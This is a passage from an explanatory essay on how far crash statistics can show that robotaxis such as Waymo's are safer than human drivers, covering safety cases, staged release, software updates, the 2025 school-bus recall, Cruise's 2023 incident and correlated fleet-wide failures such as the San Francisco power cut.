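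An assessor choosing a prior can use the Chandler study to rule out some reasons for doubting that the cars meet their goal. The study provides almost no evidence about the remaining doubt, which is mostly about new kinds of failure.

### The safety case

A company that wants to use all this evidence has to fit it together somehow, which Waymo does in its safety case.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report from the consultancy Adelard, explain how to build such a case for systems that use machine learning. The case starts from a broad claim, such as that the system is adequately safe. Its writers divide this into narrower claims until evidence can directly support or refute each one. One narrower claim might be that the engineers have identified all the important hazards, and another that the sensors detect pedestrians reliably enough.

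The people building the safety case also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. For example, the engineers may have overlooked a hazard, or the tests may have covered too few conditions. Each defeater needs an answer, which may require new evidence or a change to the car.

A safety case can include evidence that crash counts don't contain, such as how the company trains its software and what the car does when a sensor fails. It also opens the company's reasoning to criticism from anyone who can read the full case. But it usually doesn't provide a numerical measure of confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues call the calculation of confidence "very much a research topic", and say that assessors often simply judge that the remaining doubts are no longer significant.

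A safety case may therefore be a reasonable basis for letting a few cars onto the road, but it doesn't by itself show that θ is 90% rather than 60%. In the example above, that difference changes the number of miles needed by about 180 million.

### Releasing the cars in stages

A company with its first ten driverless cars needs to know whether they are likely to get through the next few months without a serious crash, not their death rate over billions of miles. Bishop and colleagues show how a period of safe operation by a small fleet can justify a somewhat longer one, which can then justify a longer one still. They call this "bootstrapping" confidence.

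Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the cars have no design fault that could cause a serious crash, and the fleet then drives 10 million miles without a serious crash. The assessor can now be at least 94% confident that the fleet will drive another 50 million miles safely. In the worst case for this prediction, a fault would cause a crash about once every 28 million miles. Such a fault had a 70% chance of causing no crash in the first 10 million miles, so the clean record reduces the probability of a fault from 10% to about 7%. If the fault exists, it has an 83% chance of causing a crash over the next 50 million miles, which makes the overall chance of a crash about 6%.

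The result depends only on the ratio of future to past miles. To be 95% confident that the fleet can drive as far again as it already has, the assessor needs a prior confidence of 82%. With a prior confidence of 50%, the assessor can be 95% confident about only another fifth of the distance already driven.

A growing fleet uses up this distance faster. If the company adds cars at a steady rate, driving another five times the distance already covered takes only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has been on the road. A sudden expansion further shortens the period for which the company has 95% confidence. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a company runs 5 vehicles for two years and then adds 10 a month, and this period drops to 10 months before it begins to recover. Adding only 3 a month during the first year of expansion would keep it above 15 months.

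This approach suits the early life of a fleet. It assumes that the vehicles and their conditions don't change, and a single serious crash removes all the confidence it provides. It also requires a substantial prior probability that the cars either have no dangerous fault or have one so rare that it hardly matters over the distance in question. Bishop and colleagues consider that plausible for simple vehicles in closed sites. For cars on public roads, they use it only as an approximation for a short first period. In their example, this period is 100 vehicle-months, or about 600,000 miles, which a company like Waymo drives in little more than a day.

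### The cost of waiting

Delay also leads to more deaths if the cars are safer than the drivers they would replace. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and David Groves, compared releasing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of the 500 possible futures they modelled in the short term, and in all of them in the long term. In some futures, it saved more than half a million.

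Early release does so well in the model because the cars start replacing human drivers sooner and continue to improve afterwards. The modelled futures differ in how quickly people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve, but in all of them the cars are 10% safer than human drivers at early release. In reality, someone would first have to show that they are. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, so no company could do it before release.

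A mistake about that 10% could be deadly. If self-driving cars did a tenth of American driving, being 10% safer than human drivers would save about 370 lives a year at the 2025 death toll, while being 10% more dangerous would cause about 370 additional deaths. The model is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from cars known to be better than human drivers, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular car is better.

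Staged release limits the damage if the first judgement is wrong. Over 10 million miles, a fleet 10% more deadly than human drivers would cause about 0.12 deaths on average, only 0.01 more than human drivers would. That distance would probably also reveal a large reduction in injuries. A regulator could therefore let a small fleet drive that far and require a clear reduction in injuries before allowing a larger fleet. Cars only 10% safer than human drivers would probably fail this test, and the lives they could have saved would be lost.

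## Do miles driven by old software count for new software?

A robotaxi company changes its driving software many times while its fleet accumulates miles. Waymo's total of 271.3 million driverless miles covers every release it has run without a human driver, most of which are now retired.

An analyst can restart the count at each release, so that it covers only the software now on the road, but this leaves very few miles. Pooling all the releases gives plenty of miles, but the result is an average over many systems. The choice is harder after a death because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, a company whose car kills someone may have to redesign it, and the miles before the death were driven by the old design.

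### What a single release can show

Suppose Waymo runs a single software release on its whole fleet for four weeks. At about 4 million miles a week, that release drives about 16 million miles. The table uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injury and serious crashes, and the IIHS data for fatal crashes.

| Worst outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Most crashes that would show the release is safer (5% level) | Chance of passing if the release matches Waymo's record so far |
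|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 60 | 47 | almost 100% |
| Serious injury or death | 3.4 | 0 | 84% |
| Death | 0.35 | no result is good enough | none |

Four weeks of driving is more than enough to show that a release has fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It is barely enough for serious crashes, since a single one would make the release fail the test. It is far too short for fatal crashes, because a release with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have a 70% chance of going four weeks without one. Showing that a release has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers would take about 34 weeks without a fatal crash.

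A bigger fleet would be of limited help. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars, which would drive about 77 million miles in four weeks. Over that distance, human drivers would be in an average of 1.7 fatal crashes, with an 18% chance of none.

Beating human drivers is also too easy a test for an update, which ought to be at least as safe as the software it replaces. Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a release as safe as its predecessors should have about 11 in four weeks. Only a count of 17 or more would show, at the 5% level, that the release is worse. A release with a 50% higher injury crash rate has only a 44% chance of reaching 17, while one with twice the rate has an 86% chance. For serious crashes, a release could have ten times its predecessors' rate and still have a 17% chance of having none in four weeks.

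### How often the software changes

The four weeks are an assumption, because Waymo does not appear to publish a release schedule. The best public evidence is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed when it recalled its software over how its cars behaved around school buses. The recall covers software from the August 20, 2025 release up to the November 5 release, 11 weeks later. There may have been other releases in between.

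The August release reached most of the fleet only in mid-September, and Waymo took almost two weeks to install the November one. Different cars were therefore running different software at the same time. Waymo also issued the November release outside its normal schedule, so the usual interval can't be inferred from the gap between these two releases.

Even if the whole fleet ran a single release for 11 weeks, it would drive only 44 million miles at the current pace. Human drivers would be in about nine serious crashes and one fatal crash over that distance, which is enough for a useful test of serious crashes but not of fatal ones.

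Outsiders can't carry out these tests for a particular release anyway, because Waymo publishes its mileage by place and not by release.

### Waymo's case for pooling

Waymo gives several reasons for pooling its releases. Splitting the miles by release would reduce statistical power. The fleet has also grown so quickly that almost two-thirds of the 271.3 million miles date from the year to June 2026. Finally, vehicle-safety researchers often pool different versions of a technology. The IIHS and a research consortium called PARTS, for example, combine several manufacturers' automatic emergency braking systems to estimate the technology's overall effect.

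This is a good defence of the claim that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers, because that record includes the miles driven by the old releases.

The comparison with emergency braking is less helpful for predicting next year's crashes. Cars with different manufacturers' braking systems share the road for years, so one bad version affects only some of them. When a robotaxi company installs a bad release, the whole fleet soon has it, but the pooled record hardly changes. If the release that Waymo's cars ran in the last four weeks of June 2026 had doubled their injury crashes, it would have added about 11 to the 183 in the record and lowered the reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 81%.

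Comparing longer periods is a reasonable compromise that Waymo mentions, and its published totals already allow a rough comparison. The reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82% as the total grew from 170.7 to 271.3 million miles, so it must have been about 82% over the added 100 million miles. The releases of early 2026 were therefore about as safe, on average, as earlier ones. This is good evidence against a gradual decline, but it can't rule out a bad release that ran for a few weeks.

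Waymo also points out that it approves every release separately. Before installing one, it checks the release against acceptance criteria for the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Good results on the road then build confidence in the approval process, and so in the next release.

This argument makes sense, but it means counting releases instead of miles. If the approval process is being tested, each release is one test of it, however many miles the release drives. If a company had approved 60 releases and none had turned out to be dangerous, then by the rule of three, up to 5% of its approvals could still be mistakes. At one release every four weeks, that would allow a dangerous one about every 18 months. Someone would also have to establish that none of the 60 was dangerous, and a few weeks of crash counts often aren't enough to do that.

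### Extrapolating from past improvement

If updates usually make the software better, the trend in past failures might help predict how often the newest release will fail. Engineers have long used reliability growth models for this purpose. These models assume that each fault causes failures at random and that engineers try to fix a fault after it causes one, so failures become rarer. They fit a curve to the gaps between past failures and extend it to predict the next gap. In the Duane model, for example, the total number of failures grows as a power of the distance driven. If the exponent is 0.5, driving four times as far only doubles the total, and the current failure rate halves.

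Zhao and colleagues applied eight such models to 51 months of Waymo's supervised testing in California. The data contained 528 disengagements, in which the safety driver took over from the software. Waymo had reported only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random among that month's miles, and repeated this to see how much the placement affected the results.

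The models gave different forecasts of how far the cars would go before the next disengagement. To decide which to trust, the researchers compared each model's past forecasts with what had happened next. If a model repeatedly gives a 30% chance of a disengagement within a certain distance, one should occur within that distance about 30% of the time. Most of the models' forecasts were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting for each model's past errors brought the forecasts closer together. The best estimate was then that a car had an even chance of driving 7,000 to 8,000 miles before its next disengagement.

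Zhao and colleagues warn against treating disengagements as a measure of safety. The count depends on the safety driver as well as the software. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, and so be less likely to take over when they should. A company judged on disengagements also has a reason to reduce them even if this doesn't make its cars safer. Driverless cars have no safety driver, so they have no disengagements to count.

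The main problem is that a growth model predicts the latest release's performance from the trend of earlier ones, and using crashes instead would not solve it. Even if the latest change has made the cars far more dangerous, the forecast stays the same until the next failure, which in a model of fatal crashes means a death. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider these models useful for planning tests but unsuitable for deciding whether a car meets a very demanding safety requirement.

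### Carrying confidence across an update

Another approach is to argue that the new release is probably no worse than the old one, so the old one's miles should partly count as evidence for it. According to Salako and Muhammad, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have extended conservative Bayesian inference to do this. The extension uses safe operation before a change to support a claim about safety after it, assuming that the change is an improvement. Salako and Muhammad also describe a method for new versions with few miles of their own, which adds the assessor's prior confidence that the software is free of faults. The staged release proposed by Bishop and colleagues also needs some such link between versions, because it assumes that the vehicles stay the same.

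Elementary probability shows how much depends on the assumption. If the old release meets a safety goal and the new one is no worse, then the new one meets the goal as well. This argument can fail only if the old release misses the goal or the new one is worse, so

confidence in the new release ≥ confidence in the old release − probability that the new one is worse

Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the old release causes at most 1 death per billion miles, but sees a 10% chance that the update has made the cars more dangerous. The assessor can be only 85% sure that the new release meets the same goal. The new release must then drive without a death until the assessor is again 95% sure that it is safer than human drivers. The conservative Bayesian formula used earlier gives the distance:

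| Chance that the update is worse | Confidence carried over | Deathless miles the new release needs | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94% | 19 million | 5 weeks |
| 5% | 90% | 75 million | 19 weeks |
| 10% | 85% | 122 million | 31 weeks |

Miles driven by old software are very useful to an assessor who is almost certain that the update is no worse, but of limited use to anyone else. Small doubts also add up over successive updates. If a company installs 13 releases in a year and each has a 1% chance of being worse than the last, an assessor's 95% confidence could drop to 82% by the end of the year, before counting any of that year's driving.

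One way for engineers to gather evidence that an update is no worse is to run the old and new releases through the same recorded situations, including every one in which an earlier release failed. Because the situations are identical, even a small difference between the releases may show up. However, the comparison covers only situations that someone has thought to include.

Keeping part of the system the same would also help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety monitor, separate from the machine-learning software, might keep the overall crash rate steady while that software changes. They caution that new driving software may make different mistakes from the ones the monitor used to catch.

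A company could also install the new release on half its cars and compare them with the other half in the same city over the same weeks. This removes the need for a human benchmark. Crashes would still be too rare to give a quick answer, but hard braking and traffic violations are more common.

The most direct evidence would be the company's own history of updates, including how many made something worse, as one of Waymo's did in 2025.

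### The school-bus recall

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. Waymo's software was designed to do this, and it also had a feature that kept its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 introduced a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Waymo later told NHTSA that, because of this change, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo said the older feature had not caused this before the August release.

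The first known case came on September 22, soon after the release had reached most of the fleet. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then carried on. Waymo found it through its own monitoring and later linked 12 citations to the same fault, all from the period between September 25 and November 14.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on October 17 in response to media reports of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA wrote to Waymo that the car came out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children who were getting off, and turned left around it past the stop arm.

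Waymo's engineers identified the fault that month while looking into a rise in such incidents. On October 30 the company decided not to wait for its next regular release and installed a fix on all affected cars between November 5 and 17.

The school district in Austin documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school. On November 24, Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had agreed to the district's request and whether it planned a recall. The district said that five of the incidents happened in November, after Waymo reported updating its software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). In one case, according to the district's letter, quoted by Government Technology, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the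 car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta reported six violations (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

Waymo filed recall 25E084 on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix, and reported no collisions. The company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin had counted another citation by December 1, two weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to a CBS News story quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*.

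Another incident in Austin, on January 12, 2026, seems to have had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was stopped.

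On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of those Waymo owns. The agency had identified "a large number of reported incidents", most of which happened after November 17, 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet reached a conclusion or published the total number of incidents.

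Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. It also argued that the recall process doesn't suit continuously improved software, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026). At the end of November, Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, partly because they did not always stay stopped when police signalled them to, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

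### Did the fix work?

NHTSA's statement shows that violations continued after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. The faulty software was on most of the fleet for about nine weeks before November 17, during which Waymo's cars drove very roughly 25 million miles. They drove more than 100 million between then and the end of June 2026. If 60% of the incidents came after the fix, the number per mile would have fallen by at least 60%. However, miles are only a crude substitute for encounters with school buses, and schools may have reported more incidents once they were watching for them.

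The citation counts support Waymo's reply. The 12 citations linked to the fault came at a rate of about 1.7 a week. At that rate, more than 30 others would have followed in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, and zero is far too few to be luck. But Waymo's cars can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation, as happened in the first known case, and citations continued for months after Waymo said it had solved the problem.

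The August release made the cars worse at something, even though Waymo had approved it. The fault came from a new prediction method interacting with an older feature, which is hard to anticipate by checking either alone. The November update removed one cause of illegal passing but left at least one other, since a remote assistant could still give a wrong answer.

The August release may still have reduced crashes overall, but whether it did can't be determined from the crash record. No car hit anyone while passing a bus, so these incidents do not appear in Waymo's crash rates, and the reduction in injury crashes stayed at 82%. Crash data alone would have missed the fault. Waymo, the schools and the police found it by counting violations, which were frequent enough to reveal a change within weeks.

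## What if every car in the fleet has the same fault?

The fault behind the school-bus recall was in every Waymo car that ran the August 2025 release. Human drivers' mistakes are mostly independent. If a driver in Phoenix falls asleep, drivers in Atlanta are no more likely to do so. Ice or fog can endanger many drivers at once, but those drivers don't all respond the same way. Across millions of drivers, the mistakes average out to a fairly steady crash rate.

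All the cars in a robotaxi fleet run the same software, so a defect in it is a fault they all share. How the fault affects the statistics depends on what triggers it. If cars meet the trigger one at a time, on different streets and days, their crashes are still roughly independent, and the crash rate reflects the fault once the trigger has come up often enough. If a bad update, a power cut or an attack triggers the fault in many cars at once, the crashes are no longer independent and the Poisson model doesn't work.

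### A fault that waits for its trigger

On September 27, Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) reported that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. Five days later, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit the pedestrian. Its software misclassified this as a side collision, so after stopping, the car tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward.

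All 950 of Cruise's driverless systems had the fault, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), and the recall covered software going back to October 2021. After spending about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The favourable statistics, which refined Cruise's report on its first million driverless miles, may still have been right. In those miles, its cars had 36 collisions and one reported injury. Cruise's benchmark for human ride-hail drivers was 11.8 crashes with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles, so a 74% reduction implies about 3 such crashes. If the cars crashed as often as human drivers, there would be less than a 1% chance of so few. But a fault that causes one collision every 10 million miles has a 90% chance of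 causing none in the first million. Cruise said that its record was only beginning to gain statistical power, though it also called the evidence "compelling".

Even a fault that causes only one collision every 10 million to 100 million miles would produce collisions at 5% to 48% of Waymo's human benchmark rate for serious crashes. The comparison is loose, because Cruise counted collisions that risked a serious injury, while the benchmark counts actual injuries and deaths. At 48%, two such faults would put a fleet close to the human rate even if it otherwise drove perfectly.

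More miles would eventually expose a fault shared by every car. Even if the fault caused a collision only once every 100 million miles, there would be a 93% chance of at least one collision in the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven. If it caused one every billion miles, the chance would be only 24%.

When every car in a fleet has the same fault, a single crash can be a good reason to stop them all. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits without waiting for the fleet to drive more miles, citing both unsafe performance and misrepresentation of safety information (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Cruise stopped its whole driverless fleet two days later. Teoh and colleagues note that one crash was enough to shut down Cruise's programme, as another had been for Uber's.

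### Thirteen wrong turns

A shared fault can also cause a cluster of incidents without the whole fleet failing. In June 2026 Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all of its cars that could drive on freeways without a human driver, because their software could take them into closed construction zones at speed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, this happened once in Phoenix on April 11 and five times there on April 19, when cars drove past signs closing freeway ramps. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way.

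The filing mentions no collisions. Twelve of these 13 incidents happened on just two days. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same roadworks.

Under the Poisson model, the variance of a count (the square of its standard deviation) equals its mean. Clustering makes the variance larger, which statisticians call overdispersion. A simple way to write it is

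variance = φ × mean

where φ is 1 for independent events and higher for clustered ones. The confidence interval becomes wider by a factor of about √φ. If events come in independent groups, φ is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of events. For groups of 1, 5 and 7, this gives

φ = (1² + 5² + 7²) / (1 + 5 + 7) = 75/13 ≈ 5.8

An interval for the rate of these incidents should therefore be about 2.4 times as wide as the Poisson interval. Three groups are too few to estimate φ precisely, and Waymo's filing mentions other events without giving their dates, but 13 independent incidents would almost never fall on only three days.

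The same thing can happen with crashes. Earlier, 20 crashes in 10 million miles gave an interval from 1.22 to 3.09 crashes per million miles. If those 20 had come from four incidents with five crashes each, there would be only four independent events, and the interval would run from 0.54 to 5.12.

Road-safety researchers are used to this problem. Crash counts usually vary more than the Poisson model allows, as *Impact of Narrow Lanes on Arterial Road Vehicle Crashes* (2019) points out, and one remedy is the "quasi-Poisson" model, which uses a factor like φ. *A flexible regression model for count data* (2010) compares several models of crashes at intersections in Toronto, and the Poisson model gives much smaller standard errors than the others, making the results look more certain than they are. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) uses a negative binomial model, in which the variance is usually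 written as

variance = mean + κ × mean²

so the excess grows quickly as the expected count rises. In these studies, much of the extra variation probably comes from some roads being more dangerous than others. The formulas work just as well when the cause is shared software.

Waymo's main result on injuries, an 82% reduction, holds despite clustering. Even if φ were 10, the interval would run only from about 74% to 90%.

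But even a very weak correlation between cars is a problem in a large fleet. Suppose each of N cars has the same small chance of crashing in a given week, and the correlation between any two cars is ρ. Then φ = 1 + (N − 1)ρ. If ρ is just 0.001, φ is about 5 for a fleet of 4,000 cars and 21 for a fleet of 20,000.

Analysts can estimate φ by comparing crash counts from many similar weeks, but this picks up only the kinds of clustering that have already happened.

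### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to, but the cars sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road.

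A small team of assistants can serve a large fleet only because cars usually need help at different times. The power cut made them all need help at once, and the service as a whole failed, even though each car's request may have been sensible.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA, though that figure may count stoppages rather than cars, since Fortune (2025) put the company's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and were once kept on hold for 53 minutes (KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*). Waymo told a state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles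 in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Almost none of this would appear in a crash rate. If a patient is harmed because an ambulance is 40 minutes late, nobody counts the harm as a robotaxi injury.

Other fleets have stalled too. More than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan on the evening of March 31, 2026, leaving some passengers stuck for up to 90 minutes (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The cause was still unclear more than a week later. KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck on July 4 in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours.

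There have now been three mass stoppages in less than seven months, so simultaneous failures are not especially rare. They have done limited harm because the cars stopped, which is usually the safest response when the software can't handle a situation, though less so on a freeway or an evacuation route. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the prospect of hundreds of stalled robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

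An attack could be worse than an accidental fault, because an attacker can choose the moment and may want the cars to do something other than stop. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that communication links between cars and their surroundings give attackers many more ways to break in. Past miles are poor evidence about this risk, because a record with no successful attacks may only mean that no capable attacker has tried.

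### Ten good years

Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, about what Waymo drives now, and causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles in ordinary driving, or 0.2 deaths a year. If it also has a 1% chance each year of a fleet-wide failure that kills 100 people, that risk adds an average of one death a year. The expected total is then 1.2 deaths a year, six times the figure for ordinary driving.

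The fleet still has a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of going ten years without the failure. In that case, it would have driven 2 billion miles with about two deaths, compared with about 22 for human drivers over the same distance. It would easily pass the statistical tests for a lower death rate, even though the estimate of 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles would be far too low.

The yearly chance of failure varies across the table. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 2.2 deaths a year over the same distance.

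| Yearly chance of a failure that kills 100 | Expected deaths a year | Expected deaths per 100 million miles | Chance of ten years without the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 99% |
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.60 | 90% |
| 2% | 2.2 | 1.10 | 82% |
| 5% | 5.2 | 2.60 | 60% |

If the annual chance of a fleet-wide failure is 1%, the fleet is still much safer than human drivers. At 2% it is no safer than they are, but there is an 82% chance that no such failure happens for a decade, and during that time the fleet would look 91% safer.

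By the rule of three, it would take about 300 years without a fleet-wide failure to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. More cars wouldn't help much, because each year gives the whole fleet roughly one chance to fail, whether it drives 200 million miles or 2 billion. A bigger fleet would also kill more people if it failed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves more generally that when AI agents share a model, the cost of a bad model update doesn't average out as the group grows.

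The 1% and the 100 deaths are invented, and nobody has good figures to replace them. To estimate real ones, engineers would have to study what could make many cars fail together and how the cars would behave if they did.

### What doubt about independence does to confidence

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to an assessor who isn't sure that miles are independent. In its model, a fatal mile may make the next mile more likely to be fatal, and the assessor states the probability that failures cluster in this way.

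The earlier assessor is 90% sure that the cars cause at most 1 death per billion miles. If miles are independent, 75 million miles without a death raise the assessor's confidence that the cars are safer than human drivers to 95%. If the assessor also allows a 5% chance that failures cluster, the confidence guaranteed by Salako and Zhao's method peaks at about 93% after about 210 million miles without a death, then falls to 87% by a billion.

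Safe driving could reduce confidence in a fleet's safety because the worst case includes a fleet whose miles are so tightly linked that either all of them are fatal or none are. Such a fleet can have a clean record of any length, whereas a fleet that only just meets the goal should eventually have a death. The longer the record stays clean, the more likely the tightly linked fleet becomes by comparison.

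No real fleet has clustering so extreme that every mile has the same outcome as the one before. A single death followed by many safe miles rules that out, which is why Salako and Zhao find that a few failures can eventually allow more confidence than none, though only after far more driving. Waymo's fatal crashes were isolated, so they count against such clustering. They are much weaker evidence against a fleet-wide failure, because the model links only consecutive miles. Cars in a fleet could fail independently for years until one update or power cut affected them all.

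### Fixing every car at once

Shared software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct a fault in every car. When one human driver learns from a mistake, the others go on making it. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven cars entered the Bay Area roadworks. It began installing new software on June 16 and had it on every driverless car by June 29. The cars kept operating on ordinary streets in the meantime, Waymo told ABC13 Houston (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026).

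A company can also reduce the danger before it has a permanent fix. In spring 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). By April 20, all the affected cars had updated maps and tighter weather limits, though the permanent fix was still in development, according to NHTSA.

After San Francisco's December power outage, Waymo added a way to alert its whole fleet to a regional outage. With that alert, cars don't need to request help when they reach dark traffic lights, a Waymo director says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

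These corrections work best when a fault's first effects are minor. They can also be incomplete. A month after the April incidents led to freeway restrictions, the cars got into roadworks again by a different route. Withdrawing the cars can be difficult too. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on the day of the power cut, but many of its cars were already stuck in traffic. The connection that lets a company repair or stop every car within hours could also carry a bad update, or an attacker's command, to all of them.

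No failure of a driverless fleet is known to have killed several people at once, which is encouraging, but the record is short. Waymo has run a public service for about six years without such a failure, so we can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of one is below about 40%. Even 30 failure-free years, added up across companies, would only lower that limit to about 10%. The better reason for optimism is that the cars ended up standing still in the mass stoppages so far.

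### Smaller fleets, slower updates and mixed software

A regulator could limit how many cars run the same software, or how many operate in one city. Suppose ten separate fleets replaced the one in the example, each with a tenth of the cars and its own 1% yearly chance of a failure that kills 10 people. The expected toll would stay at 1.2 deaths a year, but the worst single failure would kill 10 people instead of 100. The chance of at least one failure within ten years would be 63%, so the danger would probably be discovered while it was still fairly small.

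The drawback is that each fleet would need a separate demonstration of safety. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year needs about 16 months to drive 275 million, while one driving 20 million needs almost 14 years. A cap on the total number of cars would also lead to more deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers. In the example with a 1% chance of failure, human drivers would cause one more death a year than the fleet, even allowing for that chance.

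Installing an update gradually limits how many cars a new fault can reach. If a company puts a new release on 1% of its cars and it fails immediately, the other 99% are unaffected. But a rare fault could take years to appear. In a fleet of 4,000, 1% is 40 cars, which together drive about 40,000 miles a week at about 1,000 miles each. If a fault causes one collision every 10 million miles, those cars would take nearly five years, on average, to have one. The first known school-bus violation with the August 2025 release came after most of the fleet had it. Gradual installation also doesn't protect against weaknesses that the old and new releases share, such as reliance on remote assistants during a power cut. And if the update fixes a dangerous fault, installing it gradually leaves some cars with that fault for longer.

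Running different software on different cars should help most with simultaneous failures, but only if the versions fail in different situations, and often they don't. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs written independently by people to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures.

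Even separately written software would meet the same fog and the same dark traffic lights, and two consecutive releases from one company have more in common than that. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) makes a similar point about backup systems within a car, where using different kinds of sensor reduces common weaknesses but can't remove them all. Dividing a fleet may also help less than expected. In the model of interacting AI agents in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, splitting a fleet into m independent groups reduces one part of the risk only in proportion to 1/√m, so halving that part takes four groups.

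Running different software within a fleet also makes the crash statistics harder to use. If half of Waymo's cars ran a different system, each system would drive about 2 million miles a week. Each would then need about 32 months, instead of 16, to drive 275 million miles, which without a death would be enough to show a lower death rate than human drivers. Pooling the two records would be quicker but, as with successive releases, would give only the average rate across both systems.

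## Do past miles count for new cities, roads and weather?

All 271.3 million driverless miles in Waymo's published record come from five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash comparison covers only surface streets, and Waymo says these areas get no appreciable snow. By late 2026, Waymo was also carrying passengers in cities such as Denver and Miami. How far the record applies there depends on how much a fleet's crash rate changes with driving conditions.

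### An average over conditions

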